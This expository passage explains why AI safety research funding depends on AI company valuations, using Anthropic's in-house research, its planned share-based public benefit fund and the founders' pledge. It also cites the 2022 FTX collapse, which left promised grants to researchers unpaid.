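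Research on AI safety, which tries to keep powerful systems reliable and under human control, is more exposed because so much of it depends on AI companies or on people who own shares in them. Much of the work is done inside the companies. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit. If a company's budget shrank, its safety research would have to compete with its other work for less money.

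Donors' money would shrink with the market. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, with another 2%, at the board's discretion, for every 50% that the company gains in value above a baseline. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of November, 5% is worth $75 billion. If the price halved, the fund would be worth $37.5 billion and the company would not add the extra shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) makes the same point about the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, which was worth $112 billion at the time. The founders can also withdraw the pledge.

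A funder's collapse has put researchers' grants at risk before, even though the researchers had made no exaggerated claims about AI. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was paying for a charitable fund that had promised more than $160 million in grants within a few months, some of it for AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Researchers who had hired people or signed leases because they were counting on a grant learned that the money might never arrive, or that they might have to give back what they had already spent.
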